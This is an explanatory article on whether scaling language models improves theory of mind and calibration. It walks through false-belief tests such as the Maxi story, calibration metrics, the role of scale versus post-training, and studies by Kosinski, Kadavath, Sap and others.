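# Whether scaling language models improves theory of mind and calibration

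## What theory of mind, calibration and scale mean

A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Over several years, developers scaled up the models by making them larger and training them with more text and computing power, and the models became far more capable. Researchers disagree about whether scaling also improves two abilities. One is theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others and to predict their behaviour from them. The other is calibration, the match between how confident a system is in its answers and how many of those answers are right. Both depend on distinguishing a belief from the facts it is about, though theory of mind concerns other people's beliefs and calibration concerns one's own. Psychologists and statisticians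 had developed measures of both abilities long before anyone applied them to chatbots.

### The Maxi story

The best-known test of theory of mind dates from 1983, when Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner of the University of Salzburg told children aged three to nine a story about a boy called Maxi. In the version on the psychology website PsyBlog, Maxi sees his mother put chocolate for a cake in a blue cupboard, then goes out to play. While he is away, she uses some of the chocolate and puts the rest in a green cupboard. The children were asked where Maxi would look for the chocolate when he came home.

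The right answer is the blue cupboard, because Maxi doesn't know about the move. Children had to answer correctly in two separate stories to count as right. None of the 3–4-year-olds did, compared with 57% of the 4–6-year-olds and 86% of the 6–9-year-olds. Forgetting explains little of this, since only about 20% of the 4–6-year-olds who went wrong had lost track of the original hiding place, according to the study's abstract, reprinted in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*. Wimmer and Perner also asked where the character would point if he wanted to send a rival to the wrong place or a friend to the right one. He would point the rival away from where he thinks the object is, and so accidentally towards where it really is. Children who had got the belief right also worked this out 85% of the time, whatever their age. Using the belief to predict something new is stronger evidence of understanding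 than a single correct answer.

The belief in the story has to be false, for a reason that the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave in 1978 and Bloom and German (2000) restate. Suppose a child knows that the chocolate is in the basket and watches someone search for food. The child can predict that the person will look in the basket because the chocolate is there, without thinking about anybody's mind. Predicting from the facts and predicting from the person's belief give different answers only when the belief is false.

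Anyone can pass a false-belief task by always naming the first hiding place. Careful experimenters therefore add a true-belief control, the same story except that the character sees the object being moved, so the right answer is its real location. Always naming the first place fails this control. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) test language models on 192 items of this kind, made from 12 stories in 16 versions each. The versions differ in whether the character sees the move, whether the test sentence uses a verb of thought ("thinks the book is in the…") or action ("goes to get the book from the…"), and which place the story mentions first and which it mentions last. Adults answered 83% of the false-belief items correctly, so a model doesn't need a perfect score to match them.

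Passing such a test shows quite a lot about a person. Kouwenhoven and colleagues cite work finding that people tend to get similar results when retested, and that scores correlate with real social skills such as detecting lies and avoiding a faux pas. Psychologists still argue over what the task demands. Some hold that children under two can pass if the test avoids complex language, while others hold that only a verbal test shows a real grasp of false belief. The verbal version is the natural one to use for a language model, but the link between test scores and social skill comes from studies of humans. Nobody can assume that it holds for a model trained on text that includes the Maxi story and its many imitations.

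The Maxi question concerns a first-order belief, which is a belief about the world. A second-order belief is a belief about someone's belief, as in *John thinks that Mary thinks that…*, the title of a study of 5- to 10-year-olds. The Maxi story can test second-order belief if Maxi sees the move through the window without his mother noticing. Maxi now knows that the chocolate is in the green cupboard, but a child asked where Maxi's mother thinks he will look should still say the blue one. "He thinks that she thinks that he knows" is third-order, and each further order adds one more mental state to track. Researchers use "higher-order" for every order above the first.

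### Measuring calibration

If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days and it rains on about seventy of them, her forecasts are well calibrated. The same idea applies to any system that attaches a confidence to each of its answers. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the two scores that most studies of language models use. For a set of N answers, cᵢ is the confidence in answer i, between 0 and 1, and zᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

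Expected calibration error (ECE) starts by sorting the answers into groups of similar confidence. In each group k, which holds nₖ answers, it compares the average confidence (confₖ) with the share of right answers (accₖ), and then averages the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · |accₖ − confₖ|

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

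Brier score = (1 / N) · Σᵢ (cᵢ − zᵢ)²

Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70 right, and 100 more with 60% confidence and gets 60 right.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Gap between confidence and accuracy | Mean squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 0.20 | 0.250 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 0.00 | 0.240 |
| All | 200 | 130 | 0.10 (the ECE) | 0.245 (the Brier score) |

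In the 90% group, the model's confidence differs from the outcome by 0.1 for each of the 70 right answers and by 0.9 for each of the 30 wrong ones. The squares of these differences are 0.01 and 0.81, and they average 0.25 over the 100 answers. Over all 200 answers, the model's average confidence is 75% and its accuracy is 65%. Researchers call a model overconfident when its average confidence is higher than its accuracy.

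The 60% group looks odd at first. Its calibration is perfect, yet its Brier score is almost as bad as that of the overconfident group. The Brier score also charges for uncertainty, and one can see this by splitting it into parts. With a for the overall accuracy, and as long as all the answers in a group carry the same confidence,

Brier score = Σₖ (nₖ / N)(confₖ − accₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ / N)(accₖ − a)² + a(1 − a)

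which here comes to 0.020 − 0.0025 + 0.2275 = 0.245. The opening term is the penalty for bad calibration. The subtracted term is a credit for sorting the answers into groups that really do differ in accuracy. What remains depends only on how many answers are right, and Yang and colleagues show that a difference in accuracy can by itself shift both the Brier score and ECE in favour of the stronger model.

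That small credit of 0.0025 points to discrimination, meaning how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. The usual measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ · P(c_right = c_wrong)

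A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The example has 130 × 70 = 9,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 2,800 pairs and ties in 4,500. Counting each tie as half gives a score of 0.555, so the model's confidence hardly helps a user decide which answers to check.

A model can do perfectly on calibration or discrimination and badly on the other. A model that put 65% on every one of those 200 answers would have an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5, and its Brier score, 0.2275, would be better than the one in the table. A model that put 99% on every right answer and 95% on every wrong one would discriminate perfectly but be badly overconfident. The difference matters in practice because poor calibration is often easy to repair after training. For example, Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that turns the old confidences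 into new ones. But an upward-sloping curve keeps the answers in the same order, so it doesn't change discrimination.

Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on how answers are grouped. Suppose a model gives half its answers with 90% confidence and half with 50%, and is right 70% of the time in each half. ECE is 0.20 if the halves are grouped separately, but zero if they are grouped together, because the errors cancel.

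### Reading confidence off a model

All of these scores need a number for cᵢ, and a language model does not come with one. Researchers get it in three main ways.

One method is to look at token probabilities. A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. For a question with set answers, an experimenter can compare the probabilities of the candidates. Kouwenhoven and colleagues do this with false-belief stories: they take the hiding place with the higher probability as the model's answer, after correcting for the fact that one word may be split over several tokens. The method works even on a model that has never learned to follow instructions. It works less well for longer answers, because the same fact can be worded in many ways and the probability is divided among them. A variant called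 P(True) avoids this by showing the model its own finished answer, asking whether the answer is true, and reading off the probability of the word "True". Both methods require access to the probabilities, which companies that sell models do not have to provide.

Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a figure. The model then writes "80%" as it would write any other text. Most users see only this stated confidence. It does not have to match the token probabilities, so a model can be well calibrated by one measure and badly calibrated by the other.

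The remaining way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often it gives the same answer. If 14 of 20 attempts agree, the confidence is 70%. Yang and colleagues list this method, self-consistency, alongside stated confidence and P(True). It needs no access to the inside of the model, but it requires twenty answers, and someone has to decide when two differently worded answers count as the same. The result also depends on the amount of randomness. With none, every attempt gives the same answer, so the confidence is always 100%. A claim that a model "is well calibrated" therefore means little until one knows how confidence was measured.

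### What grows when a model scales

"Scale" covers three quantities. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and "model size" usually refers to how many there are. Training data is the amount of text, counted in tokens. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A rule of thumb for standard models is that compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Two models can use the same compute but differ a good deal in size if the smaller one trains on more tokens. In a "mixture-of-experts" model, only some of the parameters are used to process any one token, so the total parameter count overstates the computation per token.

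The computing power a model uses while answering is separate from its scale. Asking a model the same question twenty times, or letting it write pages of notes before its final answer, uses more computing power but does not change the model.

Pretraining, the first stage of training, produces a base model, which can only predict the next token, or piece of text. Developers track pretraining with the pretraining loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. The exponential of the loss is the perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) describes the loss as a measure of how well the raw model compresses the information in text, and stresses that it does not include the later stage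 of reinforcement learning.

Those later stages are called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates examples of good answers. In preference training, it learns from comparisons between a better and a worse answer. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, such as mathematics or programming, it receives a reward when its answer passes a test. A reasoning model is trained by reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Models with the same label can differ in which stages they went through. Among the models that Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested, the instruction-following version of K2-V2 had only supervised fine-tuning, that of Llama 3 also had preference training, and those of OLMo 2 and 3 had all three.

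### Why a newer model is not a test of size

When a company's later models do better on a test than its earlier ones, scale may not be the reason. Between releases, the company has usually also changed the data, the training methods and the post-training, and it seldom says by how much.

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Kaplan said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) added in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes post-training, and a reply pointed out that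 "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. Kaplan's statement is therefore compatible with growing compute for the largest models, but it does rule out inferring a model's training compute from its abilities.

His comparisons between particular models, which Faisal (2026) reports in detail in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, are more informative. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of general capability. Such an index combines many tests into one scale, so that models can be compared even if they were never given the same tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a method for building one. GPT-4.5 reached a clearly lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.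 In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3.

These numbers should be read with some caution, because Kaplan used them to argue against a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist that companies pace themselves by pretraining loss. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also notes that the two companies measure loss on different data and that the index scores come from differing test set-ups. Comparisons between one company's models avoid the problem of different data, and differences in test set-up alone would hardly explain a rise of 22 points at constant loss. The index measures neither theory of mind nor calibration, but in those abilities too, two models may differ greatly even when their base models predict text almost equally well.

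The research group Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, defines "algorithmic progress" as a fall in the training compute needed for a given level of capability, through better algorithms or better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the two. They took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of them, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had made training 12 times more efficient, and better recipes 3.7 times. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than Kaplan's 10²⁶. The split may well be different at the largest scales because, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, many improvements do little in small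 models and a lot in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a design change saves about 10% of the compute at 10²⁰ operations and makes training four times more efficient at 10²⁵. When a gain needs both the new method and the larger scale, the credit can't be cleanly divided between them. This may partly explain why estimates of algorithmic progress vary so widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares an older estimate of about threefold a year, based on pretraining between 2012 and 2023, with 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025, when post-training is included.

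A cleaner test of size compares models released together in one family, such as the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Their data and methods are much more alike, but the larger model also takes more compute to train, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of compute. With open models, researchers can also compare the base model with its post-trained versions and sometimes, as with OLMo, search the training text for the test questions.

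Forecasts of theory of mind and calibration depend on what caused past gains. Suppose that scores on false-belief tasks rise from one generation of models to the next. If size is the cause, future gains depend on the supply of chips, electricity and text. If post-training is the cause, scores could jump with no growth in size, or stall once developers turn to training something else. The same problem arises in forecasting general capability. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup began around the time reasoning models arrived. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in a running thread on LessWrong, observes that the 2024 speedup was really OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's models had a similar one in late 2025. Two explanations of the later speedup fit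 the same past scores but give different forecasts. People have credited it to AI systems helping with AI research, which could keep speeding up progress. Nostalgebraist suspects that it was the same gain from reasoning training, reaching a second company a year late.

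## The case that scale and data will close the gaps

Some researchers think a language model should learn theory of mind and calibration as it gets better at predicting text, without being taught either one separately, because both help with prediction. Larger models trained on more text do predict it better. If the argument is right, both abilities should improve as developers keep scaling up.

### Why predicting text might take theory of mind

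Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google Research, did not always believe this. In 2015 his team began work on the next-word predictor for Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. In *What Is Intelligence?* (Antikythera, 2025), he recalls that everybody expected such predictors to stay mediocre. A program can learn that "Dumpty" comes after "Humpty" by counting which words follow which, but predicting other words takes arithmetic, common sense, knowledge of the world or theory of mind. In one of his examples, Jen's dog has died, she hasn't gone outside for days, and the sentence breaks off as her friends decide what to do. A good guess depends on what the friends think Jen is feeling.

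Researchers assumed that a program would need some special ingredient to handle sentences like that. In a filmed lecture, Antikythera's *What Is Intelligence*, Agüera y Arcas describes his shock when much bigger versions of the same kind of model began to complete them correctly: "making them bigger, apparently, was that fairy dust."

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), the Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski makes the argument for theory of mind. People constantly write about characters who believe different things, so a model trained to produce such writing "would greatly benefit from possessing ToM". To sensibly continue his example sentence "Virginie believes that Floriane thinks that Akasha is happy", a model has to distinguish Akasha's mood, Floriane's opinion of it, and Virginie's belief about that opinion. Kosinski adds that theory of mind seems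 to grow out of language in humans too, since it correlates with language ability and develops late in people who have had little exposure to language.

Pretraining rewards a model for tracking beliefs, because the loss on each word is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that word. Suppose a story ends with Maxi walking to the blue cupboard, where he left his chocolate before someone moved it to another cupboard. A model that has noticed only that there are two cupboards gives "blue" a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 (using natural logarithms). A model that tracks the chocolate but not Maxi's belief might give it 0.05, for a loss of 3.0. One that tracks the belief might give it 0.95, for a loss of 0.05. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, so it favours whatever makes "blue" more likely. It also favours calibrated probabilities, because the average loss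 is lowest when each word's probability matches how often that word comes next.

The argument also depends on the loss falling with scale, and it does. It falls smoothly enough for developers to estimate a large model's loss from the losses of smaller ones.

In an interview with Crockett (2025), *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas argued that compressing the statistics of something "forces understanding", in reply to the objection that a bigger model simply memorises more. In his example, one can memorise the multiplication table for one-digit numbers, but three-digit numbers have far too many pairs, so the only compact way to store the answers is to learn how to multiply.

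Inferring a particular ability from average loss is much less secure. Few words in ordinary text depend on someone's false belief. If one word in 10,000 does, a model that goes from guessing those words to giving them a probability of 0.95 lowers its average loss by only 0.00006. The loss could fall smoothly for years, and researchers would still have to test the models to find out whether and when they learned to track beliefs.

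### Kosinski's forty tasks

Kosinski gave 40 false-belief tasks to eleven models. Half the tasks were variants of the Maxi story. The rest used containers with misleading labels. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", reads the label without looking inside, and calls a friend to say what she has found. The models had probably seen the classic stories in training, so a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote new ones.

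Each task consisted of eight scenarios. One was the false-belief story and three were true-belief controls, in which Sam looks inside the bag, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag contains. The other four were the same stories with popcorn and chocolate swapped. After each scenario, the model completed two sentences, one about what was really in the bag and one about what Sam believed. It passed only if it completed all 16 sentences correctly.

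A model that chose at random between the two words would have a 1 in 65,536 (2¹⁶) chance of passing a given task, and about a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing at least one of the forty. If it always knew the facts and guessed only about beliefs, it would have a 1 in 256 (2⁸) chance of passing a given task, and only a 14% chance of passing at least one. Because of the controls, a model also can't pass by following a fixed rule, such as always assuming that Sam is wrong.

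| Model | Date | Parameters | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small models, including GPT-1 and GPT-2 | 2018–2020 | 0.1–6.7 billion | 0% |
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 176 billion | 0% |
| GPT-3 davinci-001 | May 2020 | 175 billion (estimate) | 0% |
| GPT-3 davinci-002 | January 2022 | 175 billion (estimate) | 5% |
| GPT-3 davinci-003 | November 2022 | 175 billion (estimate) | 20% |
| ChatGPT-3.5-turbo | March 2023 | 175 billion (estimate) | 20% |
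| GPT-4 | June 2023 | undisclosed | 75% |

Kosinski found that GPT-4 performed as well as six-year-old children, while the models that scored 20% performed worse than three-year-olds. GPT-4 passed 90% of the container tasks and 60% of the Maxi-type tasks. He also gave GPT-4 the popcorn story one sentence at a time. At first it predicted that Sam would say "popcorn". Its prediction became less certain when the story mentioned the false label, then settled firmly on "chocolate" once it was clear that Sam would not look inside.

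The strict scoring makes the jump from 20% to 75% look more sudden than it was. If errors were independent, a model that completed 90% of the sentences correctly would pass 19% of the tasks (0.9¹⁶), and one that completed 98% correctly would pass 72%. Real errors probably cluster, so these figures are only a guide, but a modest improvement in accuracy per sentence could account for most of the jump.

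The same arithmetic applies to the drop in scores when Kosinski made his test harder. *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), the first version of his study, had no true-belief controls and reported much higher scores, about 40% for davinci-001 and 70% for davinci-002. After reviewers objected, he revised the stories, and davinci-003 fell from 90% to 60%. When he added the controls, it fell to 20%. GPT-4 fell only from 95% to 75% over both changes, and Kosinski's view that its answers were robust seems fair. But the controls also raised the number of sentences per task from 4 to 16, and with independent errors this alone would turn 60% into 13% (0.6⁴). So davinci-003's drop does not prove that it relied on a shortcut.

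### Beliefs about beliefs

Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google, tested whether models could follow longer chains of belief in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*. They wrote seven stories of about 200 words, each with three to five characters and 20 statements to judge true or false. Ten statements were about what characters thought or felt, and ten were factual statements of similar length, used to check that the reader had followed the story. The researchers count the reader's own thought as the first order, so their orders two to six are orders one to five if counting starts with the character.

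They collected 29,259 responses from adults in Britain, each of whom judged a single statement. These are the percentages of belief statements answered correctly:

| Order of belief | Adults | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM | PaLM | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 96 | 100 | 100 | 64 | 54 |
| Second | 93 | 95 | 95 | 55 | 52 |
| Third | 82 | 73 | 79 | 59 | 57 |
| Fourth | 98 | 82 | 77 | 61 | 59 |
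| Fifth | 82 | 93 | 71 | 57 | 41 |
| All | 90 | 89 | 84 | 59 | 52 |

A fifth model, LaMDA, answered "true" to everything and so scored 50%.

GPT-4's overall result is, if anything, more impressive than it looks. The researchers counted the adults as right on a statement if most of them had answered it correctly, so GPT-4 was compared with a majority vote, which usually does better than a typical individual. GPT-4's lead on fifth-order beliefs, 93% to the adults' 82%, is less certain. The difference was not statistically significant, and each order had only 14 different statements, each presented in four ways.

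PaLM and Flan-PaLM both have 540 billion parameters and the same pretraining, but Google post-trained Flan-PaLM to follow instructions, which raised its score by 25 points. Size may have mattered too, since GPT-3.5, with an estimated 175 billion parameters, had also been trained to follow instructions but did no better than chance. Street and colleagues suggest that the potential for theory of mind appears somewhere between 175 and 540 billion parameters, and that models need post-training to realize it. They say that testing this would take more models with published sizes and training methods.

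PaLM's other answers suggest that it was struggling with the format of the test, whatever it can or cannot work out about minds. It got only 60% of the factual statements right, and it answered "true" 73% of the time when the question read "true or false" but 47% when it read "false or true". Supporters of scaling can therefore argue that the base model already had the ability and that post-training only made it visible, though the study can't show whether they are right.

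### Models that judge their own answers

The early evidence on calibration is cleaner. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) studied four of the company's models, with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters. All four had trained on 850 billion tokens, so the team could vary size while holding the amount of data fixed.

The researchers began with multiple-choice questions that listed the options by letter, and compared the probability a model gave each letter with how often that letter was right. Larger models had lower calibration error in almost every case. Showing the models a few solved examples reduced the error further.

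Next the models answered open questions in trivia, arithmetic and programming, and judged their own answers by P(True). Answers that the 52-billion model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers overall, and this difference grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that as models get larger, they improve faster at checking answers than at producing them. This finding best supports the scaling view of calibration, because it suggests that larger models could learn to recognize the mistakes they still make.

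The team also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. A model answered each trivia question 30 times, and an extra output learned to predict the share of correct attempts. The largest model reached an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions. Without further training it reached 0.93 on arithmetic, 0.69 on programming and only 0.61 on guessing the last word of a passage. Larger models were generally better at applying the skill to new tasks.

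Calibration carried over less well. The Brier score on arithmetic was a poor 0.194 and fell to 0.042 once the training included arithmetic, while AUROC rose only from 0.93 to 0.99. The trivia-trained model could already rank arithmetic questions by how likely it was to get them right, but it assigned inaccurate probabilities. It might also have been learning which questions are hard in general. To check, the researchers compared two models of similar ability trained on different text, and found that each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's.

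Calibration also depended on how the researchers posed the questions. When they replaced one option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got worse, and the largest model chose that option too rarely. Without worked examples, P(True) tended to stay near 50% whatever the answer. After preference training the models looked badly miscalibrated, but a single change, raising the "temperature" to 2.5, largely corrected this on three different tests. A higher temperature pulls extreme probabilities towards the middle. Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that this kind of adjustment could not fix.

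### What the closed models cannot show

The main objection to the theory-of-mind results is that they do not come from models with known sizes and matched data. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, point out that much of the published work rests on a few models, most of them closed. Outsiders therefore cannot search the training text for the test questions or tell whether size, data or post-training produced a gain. Some of the models are no longer publicly available, including the version of GPT-3 that Trott used in an earlier study.

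Under Kosinski's strict scoring, increasing model size from 0.1 to 175 billion parameters left the score at zero. The score rose from 0% to 20% among models of about the same estimated size, which OpenAI had trained differently. The biggest rise came with GPT-4, whose size OpenAI has not published. Yet *Making sense of transformer success* presents the same results as a relationship with scale and describes GPT-4 as having "over 1 trillion parameters" and the theory of mind of a seven-year-old. The first version of Kosinski's paper did offer some support for an effect of size, since davinci-001 passed about 40% of the tasks while models from before 2020 passed almost none. But that version had no true-belief controls, and the models differed in more than size.

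In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) infer from the sudden jump in performance that developers probably trained the newer models to pass theory-of-mind tasks. Kosinski's all-or-nothing scoring weakens this inference because it can make gradual improvement look sudden, but nobody outside OpenAI can rule out such training.

Kosinski replies that a memorised ending would not fit the controls or the swapped stories, so a model would still need something like theory of mind to adapt it. He calls earlier exposure to similar stories "inevitable and central to our argument", since children also learn about minds from stories and from the people around them. This is a good answer to the charge of copying, but it does not help to show that size, rather than a change in training, made the difference. Supporters can now turn to open models for evidence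 about size. Trott and colleagues tested 41 of them and found that accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, though none reached the human level.

### What supporters predict now

Kosinski predicted in 2023 that future models "will likely decisively outperform humans" at false-belief tasks and other tasks that involve working out what people think. In January 2025 he told Dolan (2025), in *Stanford scientist discovers that AI has developed an uncanny human-like ability*, that he saw little sign of progress slowing soon. He said that language comes from psychological processes, so a model that predicts language must model those processes too. He answers critics who speak of "mere" pattern recognition by saying that human intelligence may also be pattern recognition.

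Agüera y Arcas wrote in a 2022 essay that "statistics do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense", and in his 2025 book he argues that prediction and intelligence are the same thing. In December 2025 he told Crockett that critics keep picking problems that current models fail and newer models then solve, such as puzzles about ferrying a goat across a river. He thinks we should ask how well any model generalises beyond the domain in which it learned.

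Other recent work defends part of the argument without sharing the forecast that scale will close the gaps. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, say that people who dismiss models as "just next-token predictors" need to justify this further. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, agree that a simple training objective does not imply simple abilities, but they credit the latest gains to new post-training methods as well as to bigger models and datasets. A reader can accept that prediction may produce theory of mind and still doubt that more scale is the way to close the remaining gaps.

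Kosinski's claim that models may already have theory of mind is hard to refute because, as he says, no number of failures can prove that a model lacks it. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) describes his conclusion as being that either theory of mind has emerged in the models or the classic tests do not really measure it. If the tests do not measure it, higher scores on them are not evidence that the gap is closing.

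The forecast is easier to test. It would count against the forecast if larger models from one family, with the same data and post-training, predicted text better but did no better on new false-belief stories with controls. It would also count against it if the gains disappeared on the kind of test that Pang and colleagues propose, with stories whose whole structure, not just the names and objects, is unlike anything in the training text. For calibration, the equivalent result would be that calibration error stopped falling as models grew, when confidence was measured the same way at every size.

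## The case that the current approach has structural limits

Many critics of scaling accept that larger models predict text better but doubt that better prediction necessarily brings theory of mind or calibration. Some argue that text leaves out too much of social life. Others argue that a text predictor learns which things occur together but not which cause which. A mathematical proof that certain models must make false statements bears on calibration but not on theory of mind.

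### What text leaves out

*Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2022) tested three sizes of GPT-3, then one of the largest language models, on two sets of questions. The first set was 1,954 questions from SocialIQA about everyday situations, such as what someone will feel or do next, each with three possible answers. The largest model got 55% right, more than 30 points behind people. The second set came from ToMi, which consists of computer-generated stories like Maxi's, with two possible answers to each question. The largest model got at most 60% right on questions about what the characters believed, compared with 90–100% on factual questions. The smaller models never got above 55% on the belief questions, so size helped only a little.

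Sap and colleagues blame the training text, which is mostly written for a general audience. Writers skip what readers already know, so the most ordinary facts about people rarely appear. Text also leaves out the words a writer chose not to use. If someone asks where Taylor lives and hears "Somewhere in the U.S.", they can infer that the speaker doesn't know or doesn't want to say, but only by thinking of the more specific answer the speaker could have given. And most text follows one main character, whose thoughts it describes far more fully than anyone else's.

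A model learning from finished documents also never has to act on a guess about someone's mind, so it gets no feedback from the other person when it is wrong. In conversation, a speaker who wrongly assumes that a friend knows about a party can see the mistake in the friend's face. Sap and colleagues conclude that scale alone is "likely not the most effective way" to make socially aware systems. This claim is about efficiency and leaves open whether scale could eventually succeed.

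One of their results fits this explanation well. GPT-3 did 5 to 15 points better on questions about the main character than on questions about other people. In one story, Aubrey earns extra money over the summer by babysitting Tracey's children. Asked what Tracey will want to do next, the model chose "save up for a vacation", which makes sense for Aubrey. But questions about minor characters may be harder, so the gap only suggests that the explanation is right.

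More recent work adds evidence that text leaves gaps in what models know. Keller and Eisenmann describe an experiment in which Pi and colleagues (2025) made the bag in the popcorn story transparent, so the character could see what was inside. Models often missed this, but many of the errors disappeared when the researchers spelled out what a transparent bag implies. The models seem to have been able to reason about the character's belief but lacked a fact about bags that people rarely write down.

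Trott and colleagues tested how much of human behaviour the statistics of text can explain. For all 41 models, the model's word probabilities predicted people's answers much better when combined with whether the character saw the object move. If text contained all the information people use, adding this would have made no difference. Text did seem sufficient to explain a smaller effect. People more often credit a character with a false belief when the sentence says "John thinks" than when it says "John looks in", and the models showed this bias about as strongly as people did.

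The argument has also shifted from what text contains to how models learn. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) distinguishes learning by observation from learning by action. A toddler with a new toy switches freely between watching another child, trying things out and following a parent's instructions. Engineers decide what a language model learns from and when, and once it is in use it learns "essentially nothing". A person who misjudges a friend can do better next time, but a model's parameters don't change, so it can take account of a mistake only while a record of it is in the text it is reading.

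The best reply is that text records a lot of interaction. Novels, interviews and online arguments often show people misreading each other and being corrected, and to predict the correction, a model has to identify what went wrong. Post-training adds feedback from people who rate the model's own replies. This feedback did not immediately solve the problem. Sap and colleagues got similar SocialIQA results from InstructGPT, an early version of GPT-3 trained on human preferences. They also warn that models trained in simulated interactions often struggle outside the simulation.

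But they expected that even larger models would not do drastically better, and that now looks wrong. Their own paper reports that Google's larger PaLM scored 73% on SocialIQA, 18 points above GPT-3. GPT-4 later did far better than GPT-3 on Kosinski's tests and on those of Street and colleagues. Models may still learn social understanding slowly from text, but what text leaves out did not keep them at GPT-3's level.

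### Associations and causes

The argument about causes starts from the fact that a text predictor learns what usually goes together, and two things can go together without one causing the other. Working out what someone believes means reasoning about causes, since what people see or hear shapes what they believe. A model that has learned only associations should therefore fail when a story looks familiar but one detail changes what a character knows.

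Suppose that in each of 100 stories, a character leaves the room and an object is moved while he is away. In 95 of them, he doesn't find out. A model that has learned "people who leave are wrong about where the object is" gets those 95 stories right and the other five wrong, including one in which the character watches through a window. The model has learned how likely a character is to be wrong given that he left, but the task depends on how likely he is to be wrong given that he didn't see the move.

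Dupoux and colleagues argue that systems that learn purely by observation "struggle to distinguish between correlation and causation". Their examples include systems that learn from images and video as well as from text, so adding visual data would not be enough. They think a system also has to act and observe the results.

Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the paper, won the Turing Award in 2018 and now chairs the company AMI Labs. His public statements go further than the paper. At the RAISE conference in July 2026, he explained why he considers language models a dead end (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). In a talk in Seoul that October, he said that language models excel at programming and mathematics because those involve predictable sequences, while most of what happens in the real world is much harder to predict (凤凰网, *“AI教父”杨立昆*, 2026). He added that any teenager can learn to drive with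 a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. He wants to build "world models", which learn physical laws and causal relations and predict what different actions would lead to. His examples in Seoul were robots and cars, and how far the argument applies to people's beliefs is a separate question.

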